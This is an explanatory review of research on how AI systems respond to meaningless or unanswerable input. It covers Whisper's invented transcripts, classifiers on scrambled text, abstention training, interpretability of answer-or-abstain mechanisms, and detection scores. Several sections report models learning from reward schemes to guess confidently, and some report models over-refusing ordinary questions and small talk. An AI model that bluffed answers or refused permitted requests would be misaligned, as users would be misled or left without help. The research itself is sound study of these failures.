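Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, transcribes speech in 99 languages. Like a translation model, it has an encoder and a decoder, so when the audio contains no speech, the decoder can still predict English words from the ones it has already produced. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) tested Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 recordings of animals, machines, weather, plain noise and silence. Whisper produced words for 40.3 percent of them. A quarter of these transcripts were "thank you" and a tenth were "thanks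 for watching". Another common transcript credited subtitles to the Amara.org community, so the phrases probably come from online videos in Whisper's training data, much as Google Translate's prophecies seem to have come from religious texts.

The rate depends heavily on how researchers count. *Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025) reports 99.97 percent for the same model on 8,732 clips of city noise, because the study counted any output. More than half of the clips produced just the word "so". Whisper's software can discard the text when the model estimates a high probability that a clip has no speech. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) reports 76 percent on the same clips with this filter on.

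One fix is to use a separate program to remove everything except speech from the audio, leaving the model unchanged. Barański and colleagues tested this on short recordings of speech with noise added before or after it. They measured word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words spoken, which can exceed 100. The program reduced the rate from 105 to 8 percent, and also deleting the phrases Whisper most often invents reduced it to 6.5 percent. But such programs make mistakes. Wang and colleagues report that a version of this program correctly rejected only 61 percent of the clips in a set of environmental sounds.

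### Training Whisper on noise

Wang and colleagues switched off Whisper's decoder heads one at a time and found that three of the 20 in each layer contributed most to the text Whisper invented. They then trained only those three on 105 hours of noise and music paired with empty transcripts. For comparison, they also trained the whole decoder on the same data.

| Version of Whisper large-v3 | Wrote text for city noise | Word error rate on clear speech |
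|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.97% | 2.12% |
| Three heads switched off | 24.10% | 3.57% |
| Three heads trained (5 passes) | 15.51% | 2.19% |
| Whole decoder trained (3 passes) | 0.01% | 100% |

A program that returned an empty transcript for every recording would also have a word error rate of 100 percent. None of the training examples required any text, so the decoder could fit all of them by never outputting any. Training only three heads kept most of the decoder from learning this shortcut.

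Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, found a milder form of the same problem in a published Malay version of Whisper, whose training had included non-speech audio. The Malay model produced words for 9 percent of non-speech sounds, compared with 90 percent for Whisper large-v3. But it recovered only 41 percent of short spoken phrases, compared with 70 percent, and returned nothing for 58 percent of clips in which a word or phrase was repeated.

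Zolkepli's remedy was to add the invented phrases to the training data as real speech. A speech synthesiser read out phrases such as "thank you for watching" in 83 languages, and the model had to transcribe them. Zolkepli trained 33 pairs of models, each pair with different settings. The models in a pair differed only in whether their training included these 22,845 spoken phrases. The table compares the original model with the pair that contains Zolkepli's preferred model.

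| Model | Wrote words for non-speech audio | Recovered spoken phrases | Word error rate, English | Character error rate, 58 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.9% | 69.8% | 3.5% | 30.5% |
| Trained without the phrases | 15.0% | 51.1% | 4.1% | 68.0% |
| Trained with the phrases | 47.8% | 82.7% | 4.1% | 39.8% |

The original's 99.9 percent rate is not typical, because Zolkepli collected these recordings after a Whisper model had failed on them. Adding the phrases improved recovery in 32 of the 33 pairs. It also reduced invented text in 31 pairs, but the pair in the table is one of the two exceptions. The preferred model outputs more text over noise than its twin but loses much less real speech.

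The experiment can't show that the choice of phrases mattered, because adding them also reduced the share of empty transcripts in the training data from 77 to 47 percent. Adding the same number of ordinary sentences might have had a similar effect. All 66 trained models also did worse than the original across the 58 languages, but English accuracy barely changed in most of them, so a developer who tested only English would have missed most of the decline.

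Researchers can also adjust Whisper's internal activity while it runs, without training it. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala compared non-speech clips that produced text with clips that correctly produced none, and found the main directions in which the decoder's internal vectors differed. Removing those directions whenever Whisper assigned at least a small probability to "no speech" reduced the rate of invented text from 31.3 to 3.7 percent, averaged over three models and three sets of sounds. The word error rate on real speech rose by 0.3 to 4.4 points, and the software discarded 0.4 to 10 percent of real speech. Aparin, Popov and colleagues adjusted the encoder instead and reduced the rate of invented text for large-v3 from 87 to 27 percent (*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, 2026).

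### Scrambled sentences

Text classifiers have a similar problem because they must choose from a fixed set of labels. In *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021) studied models related to BERT, a language model released by Google in 2018 that developers often turned into classifiers. In one task, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers damaged one of the sentences, for example by sorting its words alphabetically. RoBERTa, a version of BERT, was 97 percent confident that "back certain distinctions imperative in is looking making on past the" followed from a sentence about making distinctions when reviewing history.

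Across the whole test, RoBERTa gave sorted sentences the same label as the originals 79 percent of the time, with an average confidence of about 95 percent. People who tried the task on damaged sentences were right 35 percent of the time, about the same as guessing.

The model did have some basis for its labels, however. When Gupta and colleagues trained a model only on shuffled film reviews, it classified 92 percent of ordinary reviews correctly, compared with 94 percent after normal training. Most of the evidence about a review's verdict is therefore in its words, whatever their order. The problem was that the models could not report that the sentence was broken, and their confidence did not fall enough to show it.

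When the researchers rejected inputs for which a model's confidence fell below a threshold, they caught only 29 to 58 percent of the damaged ones. Adding an "invalid" label and training the models on damaged examples worked much better.

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Damaged inputs labelled invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, MNLI | 87.3% | 85.4% | 97.1% |
| Inference, SNLI | 90.9% | 90.9% | 98.4% |
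| Paraphrases, QQP | 90.7% | 90.1% | 95.2% |
| Paraphrases, MRPC | 89.5% | 88.7% | 99.8% |
| Sentiment, SST-2 | 94.0% | 92.8% | 96.4% |

Accuracy fell by 1.9 points on MNLI and 1.3 on SST-2, although the paper describes the result as robustness without a drop in performance. Such a small loss is still acceptable if damaged input is common.

### What a network falls back on

Why does training on a limited set of strange examples change the response to new ones? Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's outputs often drift towards one fixed answer. That answer is usually close to the best one the network could give if it had to ignore the input. For training labels y_i and a loss function L, which measures how bad an answer is, the best constant answer is

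f* = the f that minimises (1/N) Σ L(f, y_i)

For a classifier, f* is the frequency of each label in the training data. This fits Macduff Hughes's account of what Google Translate did with gibberish.

In the networks Kang and colleagues examined, unfamiliar images produced smaller internal values in the later layers, so the output depended mostly on the fixed numbers that a network adds at each layer. This drift toward a constant output appeared in eight datasets, seven of them made up of images, but it did not occur for some inputs, including images designed to fool a network.

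A developer can use this tendency by making abstention the best constant answer. Suppose a network sorts images into ten equally common classes and earns 1 point for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Choosing the same class for every image averages 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 points, so always abstaining is better. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the points for each choice, and it abstained more often as they distorted the images more. An ordinary classifier trained on the same images almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the correct label in its training.

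Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to language models in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. These models learn most of their facts in initial training, but later training (fine-tuning) also includes questions whose answers they never learned. The paper proposes that a model learns a single blind guess for these questions and reuses it for new unfamiliar ones.

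Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on 100 questions about people's birth months, and the model already knows 60 of the answers. If the other 40 answers are spread evenly over the months, the model's best guess for a person it doesn't know is to give each month a probability of 1/12. It will then name a month for any such person and be wrong eleven times out of twelve. If the developer relabels those 40 questions "I don't know", the best guess for a person the model doesn't know becomes "I don't know".

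The developer has to relabel the questions the model can't answer, though. If the developer picks 40 questions at random and labels them "I don't know", about 24 will be questions the model can answer and 16 will be questions it can't. That is 40 percent of each group, so the model learns to abstain 40 percent of the time whether or not it knows the answer.

Kang and colleagues ran this comparison with Llama 2 7B on trivia questions. To find unfamiliar questions, they sampled 12 answers to each from the model before fine-tuning and counted how many were wrong. When they fine-tuned the model on the original labels, it gave more wrong answers as new questions became less familiar. When they relabelled the unfamiliar examples "I don't know", it instead gave that response more often as questions became less familiar. When they put the same number of "I don't know" labels on examples without regard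 to familiarity, how often the model abstained did not depend on how familiar a question was.

A second experiment is even more convincing because it taught an arbitrary habit. The researchers chose the unfamiliar multiple-choice examples so that the correct answer was always B or C. On new questions that were unfamiliar to the model, its predictions drifted towards B and C in equal shares. Recalling facts would not explain this shift.

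*R-Tuning*, an earlier method, had already used such relabelling to reduce hallucination. *R-Tuning* (2023) has three steps:

1. Ask the model every question in the training set and compare its answers with the correct ones.
2. Divide the questions into those it got right and those it got wrong.
3. Train the model on the correct answers, followed by a statement that it is sure for the first group and unsure for the second.

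A variant replaces the answers in the second group with a statement that the model does not know. The researchers tested it on LLaMA models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. On test sets made up entirely of unanswerable questions, models trained this way abstained nearly every time, while models with ordinary fine-tuning rarely did. Like BullshitBench, such sets can't show whether a model also abstains on questions it could answer. The labels also depend on what a particular model knows when the questions are sorted, so a developer who trains a larger model, or teaches the old one new facts, has to sort them again.

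### Why ordinary training rewards guessing

Unlike R-Tuning, most later training makes models less likely to abstain. Under right/wrong marking, a correct answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, so a guess with a 1 percent chance of being right has an expected score of 0.01, while abstaining scores 0. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining never gives the highest expected score under any such marking scheme, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

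They also reviewed the benchmarks that developers and leaderboards use most. Only one, WildBench, gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave very little. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers. A model trained to please them can therefore learn to guess even if nobody uses a benchmark score as a reward.

The effect is easy to see in reinforcement learning, where a model generates responses and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high reward. A common method, GRPO, samples several responses to the same question and compares each reward with the group's average. Suppose the model answers a hard question eight times. The table compares right/wrong marking with a scheme that subtracts a point for a wrong answer.

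| Response | Number | Right/wrong reward | Compared with average | Reward with a penalty | Compared with average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 1 | +0.875 | 1 | +1.375 |
| "I don't know" | 3 | 0 | −0.125 | 0 | +0.375 |
| Wrong | 4 | 0 | −0.125 | −1 | −0.625 |

Right/wrong marking makes "I don't know" and wrong answers less likely by the same amount. Adding a penalty for wrong answers makes "I don't know" more likely, though it increases the likelihood of right answers more. *TruthRL* (2025) compared the two schemes and found that right/wrong marking quickly reduced abstention to almost zero, while the penalty preserved it.

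### Rewarding abstention without causing too much of it

By the rule in the first section, a model that loses one point for a wrong answer should answer if its chance of being right is above 50 percent. A larger penalty raises that threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that an earlier method, Reinforced Hesitation, trains a separate model for each penalty size. This is expensive for a developer who needs several levels of caution.

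*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives a model 1 point for either a right answer or an admission of uncertainty, and 0 for a wrong answer. A model could earn the maximum by abstaining on every question. But the training also discourages large changes to the model's behavior, so the easiest way to earn more reward is to keep the answers that are usually right and abstain on the rest. Qwen3-8B rarely abstained before this training. Afterward, it abstained on 55 percent of the questions in PopQA, which often asks about obscure people and things, and on 27.5 percent of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It also lost some right answers, with accuracy falling by less than 15 percent in relative terms.

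*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for abstaining. Moderate rewards considerably cut wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models. Whether the remaining loss is acceptable depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. For example, suppose training removed 20 wrong answers per 100 questions but also 17 right ones. If a right answer earns one point and abstaining earns none, the total score would rise only if the penalty for each wrong answer were more than 0.85 points.

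Fixed rewards can also make a model abstain far too often, as *KARL* (2026) explains. Early in training, a model gets few hard questions right, so many groups of eight sampled responses contain only wrong answers and abstentions, and the abstentions earn the higher reward. The model soon abstains so often that it stops producing the occasional right answer it could have learned from. Once all eight responses to a question are "I don't know", they earn the same reward, so none is better than the average and the model learns nothing further from that question. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) argues that the usual safeguard, a penalty for moving too far from the original model, can stop working at the same point.

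One remedy is to set the reward for abstaining separately for each question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a study of models that search for information, estimates the model's chance p of answering a question correctly and sets the basic reward for abstaining at 1 − p. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. For a question with p = 0.8, answering earns 0.8 on average and abstaining earns 0.2. For one with p = 0.1, answering earns 0.1 on average and abstaining earns 0.9. A fixed reward of 0.5 for abstaining would also favor answering only when p is above 0.5, but the difference between the two choices would be half as large. The method also changes the reward during training if the model begins to abstain too much or too little.

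### Training on a single question

All of these methods need many questions with known answers. In November, *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) reported that one question without an answer can be enough. The question asks for the price of a 36-minute payphone call that costs 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but it omits the price of the first sixteen. Reasoning models often identify such a gap and then make up a number to fill it, as Kirichenko and colleagues had found. Qwen3-4B gave an unsupported answer in 43 percent of the cases where its reasoning had identified the problem.

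Li and Gu made two copies of the model. The "teacher" copy stays fixed and has a two-sentence instruction to answer if the question is answerable and otherwise abstain. The "student" has no instruction. It writes a response, and at each token the training compares its probabilities with those the teacher would have given at the same point:

D = Σ p_student(v) · log [p_student(v) / p_teacher(v)]

The sum runs over every possible next token v. Suppose the student has just written that the first price is missing. It gives a probability of 0.9 to assuming a price and 0.1 to concluding that the question is unanswerable, while the teacher gives 0.3 and 0.7. Then D = 0.9 · log 3 + 0.1 · log(1/7), or about 0.79. If the student changes its probabilities to 0.5 each, D falls to about 0.09. Training reduces the average of D over the whole response, so the student learns to behave as if it had the instruction.

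They did this ten times with 32 responses each, always to the payphone question. The test had 744 questions in mathematics, history and science, of which 404 were unanswerable. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

| Version | Right on answerable questions | Abstained on unanswerable ones | Over-abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.6% | 47.0% | 0.0% |
| Original with the instruction | 90.3% | 74.8% | 0.6% |
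| Trained on 1,120 mixed questions | 90.0% | 76.7% | 0.9% |
| Trained on 672 unanswerable questions | 89.1% | 83.4% | 1.2% |
| Trained on the payphone question | 87.1% | 86.1% | 3.2% |
| Trained on the payphone question with the price restored | 90.3% | 45.8% | 0.0% |

In the control, shown in the last row, restoring one sentence removed the whole benefit. The benefit therefore depended on the model practising on a question with something missing, not on the extra training itself or the subject of payphones.

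The trained student abstained more than its teacher, both when it should and when it shouldn't, so part of the gain comes from greater general caution. Training on the 672 unanswerable questions gave almost the same overall accuracy as training on one question (86.0 percent compared with 86.6), with less than half the over-abstention. Li and Gu emphasise that the single question gave better overall accuracy than 1,120 questions, but its advantage is mostly that it needs less training data.

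More than half of the test questions were unanswerable. If only 1 in 100 were, and the rates stayed the same, the model would lose about nine right answers for each additional unanswerable question it abstained on.

The choice of question also matters. Two other questions raised over-abstention to between 6 and 7 percent, and two on which teacher and student already behaved alike had almost no effect. Training for too long also hurt performance. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, scored 80.4 percent overall after four updates but only 73.1 percent after ten. Because the student learns from the teacher, the method can't help with questions on which the instruction makes no difference.

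### Whether abstention carries over to other input

Training on the payphone question changed how the model handled history and graduate science questions. On GPQA questions with missing information, Qwen3-4B's abstention rate nearly tripled, to 72.5 percent. Li and Gu also tested the reverse, training models on short questions without numbers or mathematical terms, such as one that asks for a decision but omits the rule for making it. Five such questions gave an average overall accuracy of 80.7 percent, compared with 66.9 percent for the original model. R-Tuning's procedure requires questions with known answers, but its models also abstained on unanswerable questions. That is a larger generalization, from gaps in a model's knowledge to faults in the question.

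All of these inputs, however, are well-formed questions rather than gibberish. The theory in the 2024 paper by Kang and colleagues applies to questions that resemble the fine-tuning examples in style but require unfamiliar facts, so it doesn't cover gibberish either. For input that doesn't resemble those examples, Kang and colleagues expect nonsensical output.

The most direct evidence comes from Gupta and colleagues, who trained classifiers to recognise one kind of damaged input and tested them on other kinds. The table shows the share of damaged inputs that each classifier labelled invalid.

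| Trained on | Shuffled words | Half the words replaced at random | Half the words removed | Other sentence copied and sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled words | 99.6% | 49.5% | 32.9% | 98.8% |
| Half the words replaced at random | 49.2% | 99.1% | 19.3% | 3.7% |
| Half the words removed | 94.4% | 82.9% | 94.8% | 97.7% |
| Other sentence copied and sorted | 67.8% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 100.0% |

Random replacements are the closest to gibberish. The classifier trained on shuffled words missed half of them, and the last classifier missed nearly all of them. The last classifier had probably learned to check whether the second sentence was made of the same words as the first, which reliably detects the kind of damage it was trained on but no other kind. Training on sentences with missing words transferred best to other kinds of damage, perhaps because it offered no such shortcut. But the transfer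 test did not measure how often each classifier rejected ordinary sentences, so the one trained on missing words may simply have been more likely to call any sentence invalid.

These classifiers are much smaller and older than current chat models, which already tend to object to random tokens without special training. Chat models are likely to have more trouble with input such as a garbled sentence that a reader could still decode. Neither *AbstentionOPSD* nor the reinforcement learning studies tested such input. In the Whisper experiments, models trained mainly on empty transcripts began to drop real speech, which suggests that a chat model trained to reject gibberish could also begin to reject meaningful text. To avoid this, a developer would need to include strange but meaningful text that the model should answer, such as the Jabberwockified passages or a message full of typing errors.

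## What inside a model decides between answering and abstaining

Training can make a model abstain more often, but it doesn't show which parts of the network produce the change. To find those parts, researchers record the model's internal vectors as it processes different inputs, then alter the vectors and check whether the output changes.

### Directions and features

A Transformer has an internal vector for each token, and every layer adds something to it. If unanswerable questions shift these vectors in a consistent way, researchers can estimate the shift by subtracting one average from another:

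d = (average vector for unanswerable questions) − (average vector for answerable ones)

If the vectors had only two numbers and the two averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1), d would be (2, 0), so only the first number would distinguish the two kinds of question. Real vectors have thousands of numbers, and d usually involves many of them.

Finding such a direction shows only a correlation. To test whether it affects the output, researchers add a multiple of it to the vectors while the model runs, which they call steering:

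x ← x + α d

If the direction affects abstention, a positive α should make the model abstain more and a negative α less. A random direction of the same length serves as a control.

This method works only for a property that researchers have chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder, a small additional network, instead learns to write each vector x as a sum of directions:

x ≈ b + Σ a_j d_j

Here b is a fixed vector, and a_j is the strength of direction d_j. Training penalises both the error in this approximation and the number of nonzero strengths, so only a few directions are active at once. Researchers call these directions features and work out what each represents from the texts that activate it.

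### Known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders to study Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They asked each model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then scored each feature j:

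s_j = (share of unknown names that activate j) − (share of known names that activate j)

A feature that was active on 80 percent of unknown names and 5 percent of known ones would score 0.75. The researchers selected the feature whose lowest score across the four categories was highest, so it had to work for all of them. It was active on "Michael Joordan" and on "Turquoise Submarine", an invented Beatles song. A matching feature for known names was active on "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine".

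Strengthening the unknown-name feature in the chat version of the smaller model made it abstain on nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and also on a question about a famous basketball player. Altering the weights so that no part of the network could write in the feature's direction made the model abstain much less. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The added vector was about twice as long as the model's own, so the experiment is better evidence of what the feature can do than of how much it normally does.

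The autoencoder learned these features from the base model, before any chat training. Chat training therefore seems to have connected an existing signal for unfamiliar names to the response "I don't know". The signal also affects recall. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-name feature, the attention heads that copy facts from a name to the end of the question attended less to the name.

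The smaller model's answers did not reliably reflect this signal. When asked if it was sure it knew a name, the model tended towards "yes" even for unknown names.

### Abstaining by default

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built an approximate copy of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku with 30 million features in place of its neurons. They used the copy to map how features influence one another in producing a single response, then tested parts of the map by changing those features in the real model.

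One prompt asked which sport Michael Batkin plays. Claude replied that it could find no definitive record of such a sports figure. The map suggests the following steps:

1. Features that respond to any chat prompt activate a group of "can't answer" features, so abstaining is the default.
2. The unfamiliar name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" group.
3. Features related to sports favor naming a sport, but the "can't answer" group outweighs them.

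If the question is about Michael Jordan, features related to him activate "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" group, and Claude answers "Basketball".

When the researchers activated the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt, Claude named an apparently random sport, in some cases chess. When they suppressed those features in the Jordan prompt, it sometimes gave uncertain replies such as "Underspecified". The default also depends on the chat format. The same model answered "pickleball" when it was given the start of an ordinary sentence about Batkin's sport to complete.

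This account explains one kind of hallucination. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. His name had weakly activated the "known answer" features, although the model could not recall one of his papers. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed those features strongly enough, Claude declined to answer. The model can recognise a name without knowing the requested fact, and whether it abstains seems to depend partly on the name alone.

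Some results did not fit this account. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Claude abstain on the Jordan question, and many interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. The researchers say their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose their examples from the successes. In Gemma, strengthening the known-name feature reduced abstention only slightly, so a familiar name may not suppress the default as strongly in other models.

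### The commit-abstain circuit

A broader study covers ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, gave them questions with no definite answer, questions about passages that lacked the answer, and multi-step questions with a supporting document removed. Half of the test questions were answerable. Before a model wrote anything, the researchers compared its scores for possible first tokens:

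Δ = (highest score for a token that begins an answer) − (highest score for one that begins an abstention)

The model is predicted to answer if Δ is positive and abstain if it is negative, and this prediction matched the actual response 97.6 percent of the time. Δ was higher for a random answerable question than for a random unanswerable one in 81 percent of comparisons, so the models distinguished the two kinds. But Δ was positive for about 27 percent of the unanswerable questions.

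To find the parts responsible, the researchers gave every attention head and block of neurons a dial from 0 (off) to 1 (on):

1. Adjust the dials so that Δ rises for answerable questions and falls for unanswerable ones.
2. Push all the dials towards 1. Parts whose dials stay near 0 are labelled abstention-promoting.
3. Return to the settings from the first step and push the dials towards 0. Parts whose dials stay near 1 are labelled commitment-promoting.

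The parts with either label form the circuit, which made up between 2 and 12 percent of each model.

The labels can mislead, because a part that promotes abstention can be labeled commitment-promoting. Suppose a head adds nothing to Δ for answerable questions and subtracts 2 for unanswerable ones, as a good abstention mechanism should. Turning it off would make the two kinds of question harder to separate, so the method leaves its dial on and labels it commitment-promoting. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the labels reflect a difference between the two kinds of question, not simply whether a part raises or lowers Δ. This may explain a result they call counterintuitive. When they removed the commitment-promoting parts, the models switched from abstaining to answering on 31.7 percent of questions and from answering to abstaining on only 3.4 percent.

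Strengthening the parts gave results closer to what their labels suggest. The table shows averages across the ten models. The first figure in the last row is calculated from the other figures the paper reports.

| Version | Answered unanswerable questions | Abstained on answerable ones |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Abstention-promoting parts tripled | 19.7% | 41.5% |
| Commitment-promoting parts tripled | 41.8% | 21.0% |
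| Separate network reading the circuit | 24.5% | 12.7% |

Tripling the parts that promote abstention prevented about as many unsupported answers as it caused needless abstentions, so the models abstained more often but were no better at telling when they should. The last row describes a small network that takes each part's contribution to Δ as input and decides whether the model should answer. It raised the share of correct decisions from 69.2 to 81.4 percent. The circuit therefore contains information that is lost when the model adds up the contributions. Most of the improvement came from fewer needless abstentions, although the paper mainly presents the problem as models answering when they should abstain.

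According to the paper, models give unsupported answers because the signals for abstaining arrive too late and are too weak. Contributions favored answering through the first 80 percent of the layers, whether the model eventually abstained or wrongly answered. After that, they turned sharply towards abstaining in the cases where the model abstained. This timing does not depend on the two labels. The evidence that the signals are too weak is less convincing, because it relies partly on amplifying them up to a thousandfold, which overwhelms everything else in the network.

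In one example, a passage about a Scottish election says that many of Labour's key figures lost their seats, and the question asks whose key figures returned. In Ministral 3B, the circuit's main parts contributed −5.2 to Δ, favoring abstention, but the rest of the network raised the total to about +1.4. The model replied that Labour's key figures did not return. The study counts this as an unsupported answer, though a reader could take it as correcting the question.

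### Steering towards abstention

If different kinds of unanswerable questions shift a model's vectors similarly, a single direction might control abstention on all of them. In their November study, Lim and colleagues calculated separate directions for missing evidence, unsolvable mathematics problems and false premises. The three directions were only moderately similar (cosines of 0.24 to 0.57, where 1 means identical), so the researchers extracted the component that the directions had most in common.

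Adding the direction made three models abstain on 78 to 100 percent of answerable questions that they had previously answered, compared with at most 13 percent for a random direction. The researchers then used the same direction on other kinds of prompt, with 50 of each. The table shows abstention rates before and after steering.

| Prompts | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
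| Subjective questions | 20% → 94% | 24% → 92% | 24% → 98% |
| Ambiguous questions | 14% → 92% | 4% → 92% | 0% → 88% |
| Recent or changing facts | 44% → 96% | 16% → 94% | 2% → 96% |
| Small talk | 14% → 90% | 8% → 64% | 8% → 86% |

The steered models also abstained on small talk (fourth row), so the first three rows alone make steering look more successful than it was. When a user opened with "Hey man, what's up?", the steered Llama replied that there was no previous conversation or context. Qwen's lower figure for small talk is partly due to 13 garbled replies, which counted as failures to abstain. It abstained in 32 of the other 37 replies, or 86 percent.

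Steering Qwen along the direction made it deny facts as well as withhold answers. When asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony, the steered Qwen answered "no one" and said the question had a false premise, although the answer is Cleopatra. In the main test, Qwen rejected the premise of an answerable question and still gave some kind of answer in 173 of 300 cases.

Subtracting the direction had the opposite effect. On unanswerable questions where five models had always abstained, the abstention rate fell to between 7 and 22 percent. Subtracting a random direction also reduced it, to between 58 and 82 percent, so abstention was fairly easy to disrupt.

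The direction might partly reflect differences between the collections of questions, such as their length or subject. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, reduced this problem by using pairs of questions that differed in one detail. In one pair, both questions were about when the film *Casino Royale* came out, but only one included the year 2006 to identify the version. In another set, they replaced real names with fictional ones. Directions from 64 such pairs affected Qwen3-4B more strongly than directions from unrelated collections, mainly in the middle layers. But steering towards abstention also increased over-abstention, so better-matched examples did not make the steering selective.

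These directions may also affect safety refusals. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* that refusals for lack of knowledge and for safety share a direction before they separate in the upper layers.

### Gibberish and repeated words

The experiments described above used readable questions. Their closest input to gibberish was the misspelt "Michael Joordan", which still looks like a name. Ferrando and colleagues selected the feature for its response to names, so it may not respond to "xq7 vbblr0" at all.

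The account of Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts that the model will abstain when given random characters, because they contain no familiar name or topic to suppress its "can't answer" features. *Talking Nonsense* reported that chat models typically object to random tokens, but other explanations would fit that result equally well. A direct test would check whether the "can't answer" features are active on random characters, then suppress them and see whether the model invents an answer.

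Models could process plausible nonsense more like the Karpathy question. "Fiduciary intensity" has no established meaning, but it includes a familiar legal word that might activate "known answer" features. That would help explain why models object less readily to BullshitBench questions than to random tokens, but this explanation is also untested.

*Dr. No* (2026), a study of questions about images, tests a prompt that tells a model to reply "unanswerable" if a question is semantically incoherent or can't be answered for certain other reasons. On one set of questions, the prompt greatly improved accuracy on unanswerable questions, but accuracy on answerable ones collapsed. The paper proposes steering particular features as a more selective method.

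A repeated word poses a different problem, because the word itself is familiar. On long runs of a repeated word, attention sinks form in the first few layers, before the middle layers where abstention steering works best. They also make the copies' vectors very long, which could weaken steering. Lim and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B by adding a vector of length 5.2 to vectors with a typical length of 8. If a copy's vector were 50 times longer than usual, the added vector would be about 1 percent of its length. Steering would still affect the ordinary tokens after the run, so only an experiment could show whether it works.

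Dedicated translation models probably have no comparable default, since they learn from translated sentences, not from conversations in which an assistant declines to answer. Interventions can still work on meaningless input in similar systems, as when researchers removed a few directions from Whisper's decoder. But Whisper only had to output nothing, while a chat model also has to explain what is wrong with the input.

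## Detecting unfamiliar input with probabilities, distances and repeated sampling

A developer can also leave a model unchanged and add a detector, as Mark Liberman suggested for Google Translate in 2017. The detector scores each input or output and flags any whose score passes a threshold. The system can then abstain or show the user a warning.

### What a detection score measures

Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the same measure as the AUC in the tests by Xu and colleagues. Here it is the chance that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a random ordinary one. Suppose two ordinary inputs score 1 and 3, and two unfamiliar ones score 2 and 4. The unfamiliar input scores higher in three of the four possible pairs (all except 3 and 2), so the AUROC is 75 percent. Guessing gives 50 percent, and a detector below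 50 percent tends to score ordinary inputs as more unfamiliar.

AUROC does not depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are, so a detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is gibberish, and a detector catches 95 percent of the gibberish but also flags 5 percent of ordinary inputs. Out of 100,000 inputs, it flags 95 of the 100 gibberish inputs and 4,995 of the 99,900 ordinary ones, so only about 2 percent of its alarms are right. The "yo be real" prompt had the same base-rate problem. For half of the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 percent to about 0.1 percent.

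The effect appears in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), which used a classifier's confidence to find its mistakes on handwritten digits. The AUROC was 97 percent, but only 1.7 percent of the classifier's answers were wrong, and the area under the precision-recall curve was 48 percent. That area is roughly the average precision of the flags as the threshold varies.

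### Confidence in the output

A classifier gives each possible label k a score z_k and turns the scores into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j)

Hendrycks and Gimpel used the highest of these probabilities as the model's confidence and treated low confidence as a sign of unfamiliar input. The exponential function makes this number higher than it should be. If one of ten labels scores 5 and the other nine score 0, the confidence is already 94 percent.

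A digit classifier had an average confidence of 91 percent on images of random noise, so a rule that abstained below 50 percent would have missed most of them. Yet the AUROC for separating noise from real digits was 90 percent, because the digits usually got even higher confidence. A developer has to set the threshold based on the model's confidence on ordinary inputs, rather than treating confidence as the probability of being right.

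Results on text varied. A simple classifier trained on film reviews reached an AUROC of 95 percent for product reviews. A program that labels parts of speech, trained on newspaper text, reached 80 percent for words in tweets but only 61 percent for words in blogs, where its average confidence was 93 percent.

### Perplexity

Perplexity measures the input itself. The definition in the first section is equivalent to

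perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(x_t | x_<t))

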